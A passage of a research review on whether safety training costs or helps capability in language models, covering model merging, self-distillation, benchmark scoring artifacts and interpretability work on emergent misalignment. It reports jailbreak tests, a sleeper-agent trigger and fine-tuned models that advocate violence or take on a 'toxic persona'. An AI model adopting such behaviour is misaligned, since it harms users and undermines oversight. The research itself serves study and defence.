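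Their experiments with three sets of telecommunications questions are a better guide, because they reused settings from the earlier tests. Across twelve combinations of model and task, selective merging lowered accuracy in eight, left it unchanged in one and raised it in three. No change exceeded 0.7 points, and every model still became much safer. Selective merging therefore probably restores safety with almost no loss of accuracy, and its larger gains on GSM8K probably have some other explanation.

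Overfitting is a likely explanation for Qwen2, which gained the most, because its unconstrained training made six passes through the GSM8K data. Mixing safety examples into the training also raised its score, to 72.7%, and a method that projects the update onto a "safety" subspace raised it to 74.4%. That last model was the most accurate of the versions with a safety defense but also the least safe, with 22.3% harmful answers.

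Answer format may have affected Qwen2.5's scores. Djuhera and colleagues, who required an exact match, measured only 54.6% on GSM8K for the original 7-billion-parameter model. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 66.3% in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, where a language model graded the answers. If the larger model often lost points for its format, fine-tuning and merging may have changed its score partly by changing how it wrote its answers.

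Djuhera and colleagues also varied how much of the safe model went into the blend. Using a larger share of it or merging more layers made the result safer but less accurate. A modest amount of the safe model can therefore preserve or improve accuracy, but accuracy did not keep rising with safety.

### Training on the model's own wording

The constraint can also come from the training data. In self-distillation fine-tuning, the original model is given each question with its reference answer and rewrites the answer in its own words before training, so that learning it requires less change to the model. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-2-7b-chat in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. For mathematics, they used the rewritten answer only if it reached the correct result, and otherwise kept the original.

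The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with self-distillation. The safety columns give the share of harmful requests the model handled safely, first without and then with a jailbreak (added text designed to get round its safeguards). Before fine-tuning, these shares were 99.8% and 88.9%.

| Task | Accuracy | Safe, plain requests | Safe, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 34.8% → 36.6% | 98.3% → 99.2% | 87.3% → 94.4% |
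| GSM8K | 31.9% → 34.4% | 82.1% → 87.1% | 54.8% → 65.6% |
| Programming | 18.9% → 18.3% | 96.7% → 97.9% | 83.7% → 88.7% |

Safety improved in all three comparisons, and accuracy improved in two. In the third, programming, the loss was one problem on HumanEval. Self-distillation also protected other skills. Ordinary training on software tools lowered the model's GSM8K score from 29.4% to 21.5%, while training on rewritten answers lowered it only to 29.1%.

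This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it trains on answers it generated itself. But rewriting can add detail as well as bring the data closer to the model. A chat model tends to explain its work, so its version of a solution may contain more steps to learn from. Yang and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training the model on equally detailed answers written by a different model.

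Some of the measured preservation may also reflect the style of the model's answers. After ordinary training on GSM8K, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 66% to 23%. With self-distillation, it was 67%. Such a large fall after training on school mathematics could mean that the model had started answering general requests in the terse style of the solutions. Yang and colleagues measured safety by checking answers for certain words, so a change of style could affect that measure too.

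### A model that checks its own ethics

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, combines fine-tuning with a small amount of preference training. As it learns the new task, the model also reviews its own answers and judges whether they are ethical. When it finds an unethical answer, it gets an ethical alternative, and the pair becomes an example for direct preference optimization. A frozen copy of the original model is the reference for this part of the training, whose loss counts a tenth as much as the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

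L = L_task + 0.1 · L_preference

Kolář fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on insecure code with and without the preference term. A larger Qwen model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 24 unrelated questions for alignment. Over five runs, the average score was 91 with the term and 85 without it. Kolář reports coding accuracy only as two curves, which are almost identical, so the term neither raised nor lowered it.

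That coding task was to write insecure code, so the unchanged accuracy means the model learned a harmful skill just as well as before. Kolář didn't report accuracy on a harmless task. The difference in alignment is also modest, given that the judge gave scores of 85 or 90 to some harmless answers it disagreed with.

Training took about 3% longer with this method. The method also requires the model to review its answers and build up a store of good and bad examples. It failed to detect a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger, until the trigger had activated the bad behaviour. It then corrected that behaviour.

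The rejected answers probably matter more here than closeness to the reference. When Kolář trained the model on the task and tried to steer it without negative examples, the attempt failed. The preference term also compares the model with its frozen copy only on the ethical examples, so it does not constrain how the model changes on the coding data.

### What "alignment strength" does

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) appears to show that more alignment makes a model more truthful and worse at mathematics. The researchers trained base models on ordinary conversations, then added one layer and trained it on preference data that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. When the model runs, it blends the logits from the versions with and without the added layer, much as Gan and Zhu's method does, with weight λ on the preference-trained version. Setting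 λ to 0 gives the ordinary chat model, 1 gives the preference-trained model, and 2 doubles the change that preference training made to the logits. A larger λ acts like a weaker KL penalty, so raising it moves the model away from its reference, which here is the less aligned chat model.

| λ | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
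| 0 | 57.01 | 54.29 | 82.22 | 56.37 |
| 0.5 | 60.05 | 54.83 | 77.75 | 57.26 |
| 1 | 60.65 | 56.90 | 72.71 | 58.44 |
| 1.5 | 57.92 | 59.98 | 68.99 | 59.59 |
| 2 | 54.74 | 61.07 | 65.50 | 61.05 |

Both models improved steadily on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, but their mathematics scores moved in opposite directions. Qwen lost nearly 10 points by λ = 1 and almost 17 by λ = 2, an ordinary alignment tax. Llama gained 3.6 points by λ = 1, so preference training had a small negative tax on that model. The tax became positive when Zhu and colleagues made the change too large.

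As in many of the earlier experiments, Qwen would have kept more of its mathematical ability if it had stayed closer to the reference model. This benefit can't have come from the reference model being better aligned, because that model had not yet gone through the preference training.

Zhu and colleagues traced another loss to the preference data, which contained only single-turn exchanges. On the second turn of a conversation, Qwen's score out of 10 fell from 7.0 at λ = 0 to 5.6 at λ = 2. Giving the chat model another pass through its multi-turn conversations before preference training removed nearly all of this tax without reducing the strength of alignment, with scores of 7.2 at λ = 0 and 7.1 at λ = 2.

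### The missing reference swap

None of these studies ran the reference-swap test, because none repeated its comparison with a matching reference that lacked safety training.

Djuhera and colleagues check each layer using a direction that represents safety. For Qwen2, they calculated this direction once from the unaligned base model and once from a model with extra safety training. Most of the resulting projections were the same, but they gave no accuracy figures. Changing the reference affected only how they measured safety in each layer, not the kind of model they merged in.

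*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* offers the most suggestive comparison. One of its defences finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to an "evil" personality, adds it during training and removes it afterwards. With that direction already added, the model should not need to shift its own parameters that way to fit bad data. On the Faroese questions, this defence raised accuracy from 40.7% to 48.9%, averaged over five runs. The gain is more than twice the KL penalty's, and the method doesn't penalize distance from any reference model.

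Pushing a model's parameters away from "evil" may also make it more competent, which would support shared structure. But any strong disturbance during training may work as regularization, as dropout does, and the researchers suggest that the direction may have prevented overfitting. Adding a random direction of the same length would test this. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, the same technique cut accuracy from 90.7% to 38.3%, so any link between avoiding "evil" and competence does not hold across training methods. The technique may have failed there because the model had to write its own training answers while the direction was added.

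Djuhera and colleagues' design would need little change to become a proper swap. They made their safe model by training a chat model a little further on safety examples. A control would train the same chat model on the same number of ordinary instructions, with answers of similar length and style. The experimenter would then merge each version into the same layers of the same fine-tuned model, in the same proportions. If both versions raised Qwen2's mathematics score by about 3 points, the extra safety training would not be the cause. But both would still inherit the original chat model's safety training, so ruling out any contribution from safety would require a pair that differed from the start, such as the two checkpoints Yoon and colleagues trained.

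## Checks on whether the measured gains are real

Most of the gains in these experiments are a few points on a public benchmark. A score can rise that much because the model formats its answers differently, was trained on similar test questions, or was chosen from several versions because it happened to score highest. Researchers have measured these effects, and some are much larger than a typical negative alignment tax.

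### Answer format

Partway through Yuan's eight training runs, the exact-match scorer rejected more than a third of the model's answers about company filings, almost always because the model had written a section number in a form the scorer didn't expect. The share of answers in the unexpected form later fell from 37% to 9%, so the size of the false drop in accuracy depended on when Yuan tested the model.

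A constraint that preserved the original form would therefore have appeared to raise accuracy. Yuan didn't compare constrained and unconstrained training, but Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured false gains of this kind in released models. Lyu took base models and versions of them that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and compared the two on multiple-choice tests of other subjects.

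To score such a test, a program called an answer extractor searches the model's text for its choice. On one question, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put the letter B in a formatted answer box. Both were right, but an extractor that looks only in the box credits only the trained version. The table shows the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on 500 science questions when different extractors score the same saved answers.

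| Where the extractor looks | Apparent gain |
|---|---|
| Only in the answer box | 30.6 points |
| In the box or wherever the text explicitly states an answer (Lyu's extractor) | 9.8 points |
| In the box, then for a letter anywhere in the text | 1.0 point |
| On a line that begins "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 points with public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's, so by this measure 82% of the gain was a change of format. When language models read a sample of the answers without knowing which model had written them, the share was 77%. For a 32-billion-parameter pair it was only 2%, because that base model already used the box when asked. Lyu wrote the prompts, so these percentages don't apply directly to published results. Lyu's extractor also missed some of the base model's correct answers on the science questions, so even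 9.8 points is probably too high.

For a constraint, the direction of the scoring error depends on the reference model. Staying close to a chat model that uses the required format can raise a score without improving the answers, as probably happened with Gan and Zhu's blends. Blending towards a pre-trained model could lower a score without making the answers worse. Some of the large losses that Hu and colleagues found on MATH may come from correct answers that the extractor missed because they were in an unexpected place. Scoring the saved answers again with a second extractor would test both possibilities without new training.

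A lenient scorer can also give credit for outputs that should count as wrong. One of Yuan's tasks was to sort requests into five categories by writing a label, and after training, about 11% of the outputs were not valid labels. Some were invented, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Software that accepts only the five labels can't use these outputs, so following the format is part of the skill in this task.

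### Showing that a change is small

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are compatible with no change. If a small study finds a loss of 3 points, give or take 6, the loss isn't significant, but it could still be as large as 9 points. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any change is small. The researcher decides in advance how large a change would matter, and calls two scores equivalent only if the data rule out a change of that size in either direction.

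Yuan set the limit at 5 points, or 8 of the 160 questions in each task. To pass, the 90% confidence interval for the change had to lie entirely between −5 and +5. Yuan calculated this interval twice, once from variation between training runs and once from variation between questions. At least seven of the eight runs also had to stay within the limit. The table gives changes in points from the SFT checkpoint.

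| Task | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting a filing's details | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Yes |
| Writing a software command | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Sorting requests | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

In the middle row, neither interval includes zero, so the loss is probably real, but only the interval across runs rules out a loss of more than 5 points. The eight runs produced 45 new errors on 17 questions, and five of those questions accounted for 28 of the errors. Eight runs on the same questions therefore provide less evidence than eight separate tests would.

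Scores on the three tasks fell by about 11 points on average, but no single task changed by about that much. Yuan suggests that sorting scores fell most because most of the training examples rewarded long analytical answers, while sorting requires only a label. Three tasks are too few to confirm this.

Yuan fixed the analysis plan before seeing six of the eight runs, and the verdicts are the same without the other two. But the study covers one small model and no safety tasks, and the 5-point limit is a judgment call. It would be far too wide for checking gains of a point or two.

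Equivalence testing also matters for claims about safety. A researcher who says a constraint improved capability without reducing safety needs to show that safety stayed nearly the same. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, especially if the safety test has few questions.

### Practice for the test

A model may also score higher because its training resembled the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from cheating by training on the test questions. For instance, a developer might include exam-style questions in pre-training, which is legitimate but makes comparisons misleading.

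Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the remaining gap was small and not statistically significant.

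The researchers also created the gap deliberately. When they gave practice to one group of older models and not to another, the first group gained a similar lead, which disappeared once both groups had further practice. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style. Memorizing MMLU's questions wouldn't help with these, but practice with the multiple-choice format would.

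Alignment training often includes questions and answers, so it can provide this kind of practice too. Putting worked examples in the prompt is an easy check, and it removed most of the apparent gain in Bai and colleagues' large models. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat such examples, which require no training. They also compared the base-model scores in seven papers with official or standardized figures. In most of the papers the base model's score was too low, which makes any later training look better.

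Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, give models practice without a separate training set. They train each model first on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models had this practice, that lead almost vanished, except for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which stayed ahead.

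Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training the model on half the questions and testing it on the other half, and the scores were very similar. But their method is a form of reinforcement learning, so it shows that brief training on the test can produce most of the published gain, not that the base model could already do the tasks.

Giving both models the same practice before testing them can also hide a real benefit. Suppose unconstrained training makes a model forget some mathematics, a KL penalty prevents this, and a little practice restores what the unconstrained model lost. The two models then score the same after practice, but a user who receives them without it is still better off with the constrained one. The test measures whether the models' underlying abilities differ, while the user may care more about which model works better as delivered.

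### One attempt or many

Some training makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but doesn't enable it to solve new ones. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

In an invented example, a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 5%. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 17.5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

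Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with many. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models solved, and the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25.

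In another test, adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left the score with one attempt (pass@1) about the same but made the score with 128 attempts (pass@128) much lower. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the penalty preserved a useful variety of solutions. The test covered only one setting, but it means that researchers should measure pass@k directly instead of assuming that a penalty protects variety.

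Other kinds of training may let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger model did this, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can too if it uses a curriculum.

An improvement with one attempt is still valuable to a user who wants one answer and can't check 128 of them, but it is better evidence of reliability than of new ability. Bai and colleagues' programming result is stronger evidence of new ability, because their largest model improved with 100 attempts as well as with one.

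### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

Random rewards should, on average, push the model towards any kind of answer as much as away from it. Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to GRPO's limit on the size of each update, which can favour the kinds of answer the model already tends to give. Qwen reasoned by writing code, without running it, in 65% of answers before training and over 90% afterwards.

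*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes two rival explanations for gains from random rewards. One is that the model had seen the test during pre-training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other is that strong models can benefit from random rewards even without contamination, since gains also appear outside the Qwen family and the bias from GRPO's limit is too small for a model to learn from. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that training with random rewards and this limit mainly changes the model's entropy. The review leaves the question open.

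Part of the gain may have come from an unfairly low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that the chat template, the standard layout for a conversation, substantially lowered the base model's accuracy. The model's instruction-tuned version gained very little from random rewards. This fits the account in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) that random rewards help a model use abilities it can already reach from the prompt.

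Many experiments with constraints also used Qwen models and mathematics tests, so their gains need to be confirmed on another model family and on newer problems. The benefit of random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. Zhang and Ba's moving reference, tested on a Qwen-based model, also helped less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024.

Random training also suggests a control for studies that merge in a safety-trained model. Experimenters could replace the safety-trained update with a random change of the same size. If accuracy rose just as much, the content of the reference model would not explain the gain.

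### Choosing the best result

Researchers usually try several penalty strengths or mixing shares and report the best. This favours the constraint, because the options include having no constraint. For example, if the search includes α = 1 (the trained model without blending), the best blend can't score lower than that model on the questions used to choose it, but it can easily score higher by luck.

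If ten settings are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Neighbouring settings tend to make the same mistakes, so the bias is usually smaller, but it can still be as large as many reported gains.

Measured gains are more trustworthy when researchers choose the setting on one set of questions and report results on another. Farn and colleagues did this when they merged fine-tuned models with their aligned originals, and the merged model scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons. If merging made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the merged model would win at least nine about 7% of the time. The result is therefore suggestive but not strong evidence that merging improves accuracy, though merging clearly made the models safer. Djuhera and colleagues chose their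 settings on the test questions and found gains on GSM8K, but these gains mostly disappeared when they reused the settings on new tasks.

Differences of a point or less are hard to detect even without selection. If two models answer the same n questions, b is the number that only the first gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right, the standard error of the difference in their scores is roughly

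√(b + c) / n

If, on a 1,000-question test, the constrained model correctly answers 55 questions that the unconstrained model gets wrong, and the reverse happens on 45, the constrained model leads by 1 point. The standard error is also 1 point, so this result is weak evidence of a gain. The smallest improvements that Lin and colleagues reported for released chat models need this check, whereas WARP's 11-point lead on GSM8K is too large to be likely due to chance.

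The formula covers only the choice of questions, but training the same model again can also change its score. Yuan's eight runs used the same data and starting checkpoint, yet the change in extraction accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.75 points to a gain of 2.5. The average change was close to zero, but a researcher with only one run could have reported a tax or a bonus.

### Safety scores that track capability

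The safety score can also mislead. If a supposed safety test mostly measures general ability, any method that makes a model more capable will seem to have a negative alignment tax. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as progress on safety, and proposes a way to detect the problem.

They collected the scores of many models on 12 capability benchmarks and rescaled each benchmark to have the same mean and variance. They then combined the scores into one number per model:

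C_i = Σ_j w_j B_ij

B_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j. The weights w_j come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. For 26 chat models, C accounted for about 71% of the variation. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by C and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

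MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had a 62.1% correlation. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so these two measures of alignment look much like further capability tests. Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 40% as low. They write in a summary of the work, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, that about half the safety benchmarks they examined were highly correlated with general capabilities.

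Some experiments measure alignment by how often people or language models prefer a model's answers. When this win rate rises together with a benchmark score, both may be measuring the same improvement. The rate of harmful answers measures safety more directly, although it needs its own checks.

A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark measures only capability. Safety and competence might share structure, so that improving one tends to improve the other. Companies with more computing power may also do more safety training, which would make safety and capability correlate even if neither affected the other. A correlation across finished models can't distinguish these possibilities or show what a particular KL penalty would do to one model.

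*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) applies a similar analysis to tests of AI agents and suggests that misalignment scores depend heavily on the developer. In an initial group of 21 models, the absolute correlation between capability and misalignment test scores was 0.45. It fell to 0.16 when 19 more models were added. Among models from the same organization, the correlations varied in sign and averaged near zero. Differences in scores between organizations remained after the researchers adjusted for capability.

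One of their jailbreak tests had a different problem, because 11 of 22 models refused every request and so got the same perfect score. A test like this can't show whether a constraint made one of those models safer, or whether a capability gain came with a small loss of safety. Averaging over three published jailbreak templates left no model with a perfect score.

### A checklist for a claimed negative tax

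- Compare the constrained model with its starting point and with an unconstrained run that stopped at its own best moment.
- Name the answer extractor, report how often it finds an answer from each model, and score the saved answers again with a second one.
- Give both models the same worked examples or practice, and report results with many attempts as well as one.
- Repeat the experiment on another model family and on problems newer than the models.
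- Choose the penalty or mixing share on separate questions, then report several training runs with confidence intervals.
- Show that safety stayed within a limit set in advance, using a test that doesn't simply track capability and that models can still fail.
- If the gain survives, swap the reference model for an equally capable one without safety training.

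## Evidence from inside models on whether safety and competence share structure

If safety and competence share structure inside a model, changing one should change the other, and the overlap should be visible in its weights or internal activity. Research on emergent misalignment has found strong links between different kinds of bad behaviour, but much weaker ones between bad behaviour and low ability. Other experiments have removed harmful behaviour or added safety with little loss of general skills, which suggests the overlap is limited.

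### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security flaw. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a user flawed code.

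The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, give the original rate as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both training runs.

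Training on bad advice causes stronger misalignment than training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including mathematics, science and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in every case. After training on bad car advice, for example, it listed robbing a bank first among ways to make quick money. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not cause broad misalignment.

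Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so emergent misalignment can't simply be the loss of earlier safety training.

### The features behind it

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space. Of the 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 that had become most active after training on bad answers. They tested each one by steering, which means adding the feature to the model's activity or subtracting it while the model writes.

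Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on speech by morally questionable characters in pre-training text and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

They suggest that pre-training teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they are likely to give such advice, and the model takes on the rest of their behaviour too.

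In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature raised an aligned model's rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62%, and could bring a misaligned model's rate close to its original level. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared how fine-tuning changed a model's internal activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The two sets of changes overlapped moderately to highly, as we would expect if the narrow training had strengthened something general.

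These results show that insecure code, bad advice and malice share structure. The mathematics result comes closest to linking safety with competence, because training a model to give wrong answers also made it malicious. But a model that gives wrong answers because it has adopted a malicious persona may still be able to produce the right ones. Wang and colleagues also found that the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could increase factual errors.

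The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1% in the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. If the model had lost a general ability, relearning it would probably have taken much more training.

### Misaligned models can stay competent

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested the models' science knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They also measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous advice, on prompts outside the subject of the training data.

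For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, Δ is 0.5, because the model has moved halfway to the worst possible rate. The table averages Δ over behaviours and datasets, and gives the other changes in percentage points.

| Model | Misalignment shift (Δ) | Capability | Coherent answers |
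|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability. The two Gemma 3 models became misaligned to almost the same degree, yet one lost nearly 6 points and the other gained 1.3. Across all eight models, the correlation between misalignment and the change in capability is about −0.66, but without Ministral it is only −0.24.

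However, the share of coherent answers to open questions fell by at least 11 points in six models, so fine-tuning damaged something that the capability tests mostly missed. We could attribute this damage to misalignment only if models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed less of it.

Truthfulness can fall as well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites an accuracy of 47.4% on TruthfulQA for emergently misaligned models, below the original model's. But a deceptive model will score badly on this test even if it can produce the right answers. When the researchers trained a misaligned GPT-4o on another 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, its TruthfulQA accuracy was close to the original model's. It still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight original questions when the prompt included instructions like those in its coding data.

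A constraint that keeps the toxic persona inactive during fine-tuning should therefore make a model safer, but these results give little reason to expect it to raise mathematics scores too.

### The search for a safety subspace

Researchers can also look for overlap by comparing how different kinds of training change a model's weights. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues did this with five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, then used singular value decomposition to split the difference into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the change each accounts for. The top directions are a candidate "safety subspace".

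They then fine-tuned the aligned model on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay along the top directions. As a control, they instead kept the part that lay along the same number of random directions. If the top directions were specific to safety, keeping them should have affected harmfulness much more than mathematics.

The table shows the results of keeping half the directions. Each cell gives GSM8K accuracy, followed by a harmfulness score from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

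| Model | Before fine-tuning | Alignment directions | Random directions | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% / 1.55 | 55% / 1.80 | 52% / 1.68 | 60% / 2.16 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% / 1.47 | 65% / 1.69 | 64% / 1.57 | 73% / 1.99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% / 1.30 | 75% / 1.60 | 75% / 1.48 | 81% / 1.96 |

In the two smaller models, the alignment directions preserved more of both the mathematical gain and the harm than random directions did. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they preserved more of only the harm. Removing the top directions lowered mathematics scores faster than removing random ones did, but lowered harmfulness at about the same rate, so it didn't isolate the harm either.

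Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of two updates overlap:

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ list the main directions of the two updates, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions in each. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. The overlap was greatest between the mathematics and harmful updates when the researchers started from standard aligned models, and between the mathematics and safety updates when they started from base models they had trained only on safe answers.

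This is some of the best evidence that safety and competence overlap. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. However, training a base model on safe answers also teaches it to answer questions at all, so the overlap could come from that more basic skill.

Squaring removes the sign from the overlap measure, as it does from Young's tax rate, so the measure can't show whether safety helps or harms mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the other updates with the reversed alignment update, but reversing an update leaves its set of directions unchanged. Their result is therefore compatible with a tax, a bonus or a mixture of the two.

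### Pruning harmful behaviour

Pruning sets selected weights to zero to find out what they do. In an early study, Wei and colleagues (2024) found that the weights responsible for safety made up less than 3% of a model, according to Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. The newer study looks for the weights that a model needs to write harmful answers. It scores each weight w by

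I = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model is unlikely to write that answer. A negative score means that removing the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues took the weights with the most negative scores, left out any that mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the rest to zero.

Pruning 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion parameters) greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. General skills stayed largely intact, with the biggest loss in instruction following, partly because the pruned models refused too often. Weights that the researchers found using only requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

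The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. A little fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so pruning must have left the underlying knowledge in place.

The method is biased towards finding separable weights, because it excludes any that ordinary tasks also need. Even so, when Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from other skills. They also point out that the pruned weights are necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, since a model reduced to these weights alone stops working.

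Alignment training seems to create much of the separation between harmful behaviour and general skills. Reducing harmful answers usually reduced general ability more in pre-trained models than in their aligned versions. Orgad and colleagues tracked OLMo 3 7B through training and found that the separation grew gradually. It depended mostly on the model's ability to refuse until preference training, after which they could impair harmful answers even with refusal disabled. If alignment does separate harmful behaviour from general skills, a safety-trained reference model may have less of the shared structure that a capability bonus would need.

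Orgad and colleagues also pruned weights linked to emergent misalignment before fine-tuning a model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The model still learned to give the bad advice, but its misalignment spread much less to other subjects. Pruning the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect. Refusing harmful requests and having a good character therefore seem to depend on partly different weights, and each could relate to competence differently.

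These findings are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because a few tens of thousands of weights may matter mainly for harmful answers even though the largest changes during alignment affect almost everything the model does.

### Projecting safety updates away from general skills

If we know which parts of a safety update would affect general skills, we can remove them before changing the model. Niu and colleagues do this with null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO). They run general text through the model and record the inputs to each layer in a matrix, K. A layer with weights W turns these inputs into WK. If the safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

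(W + Δ)K = WK

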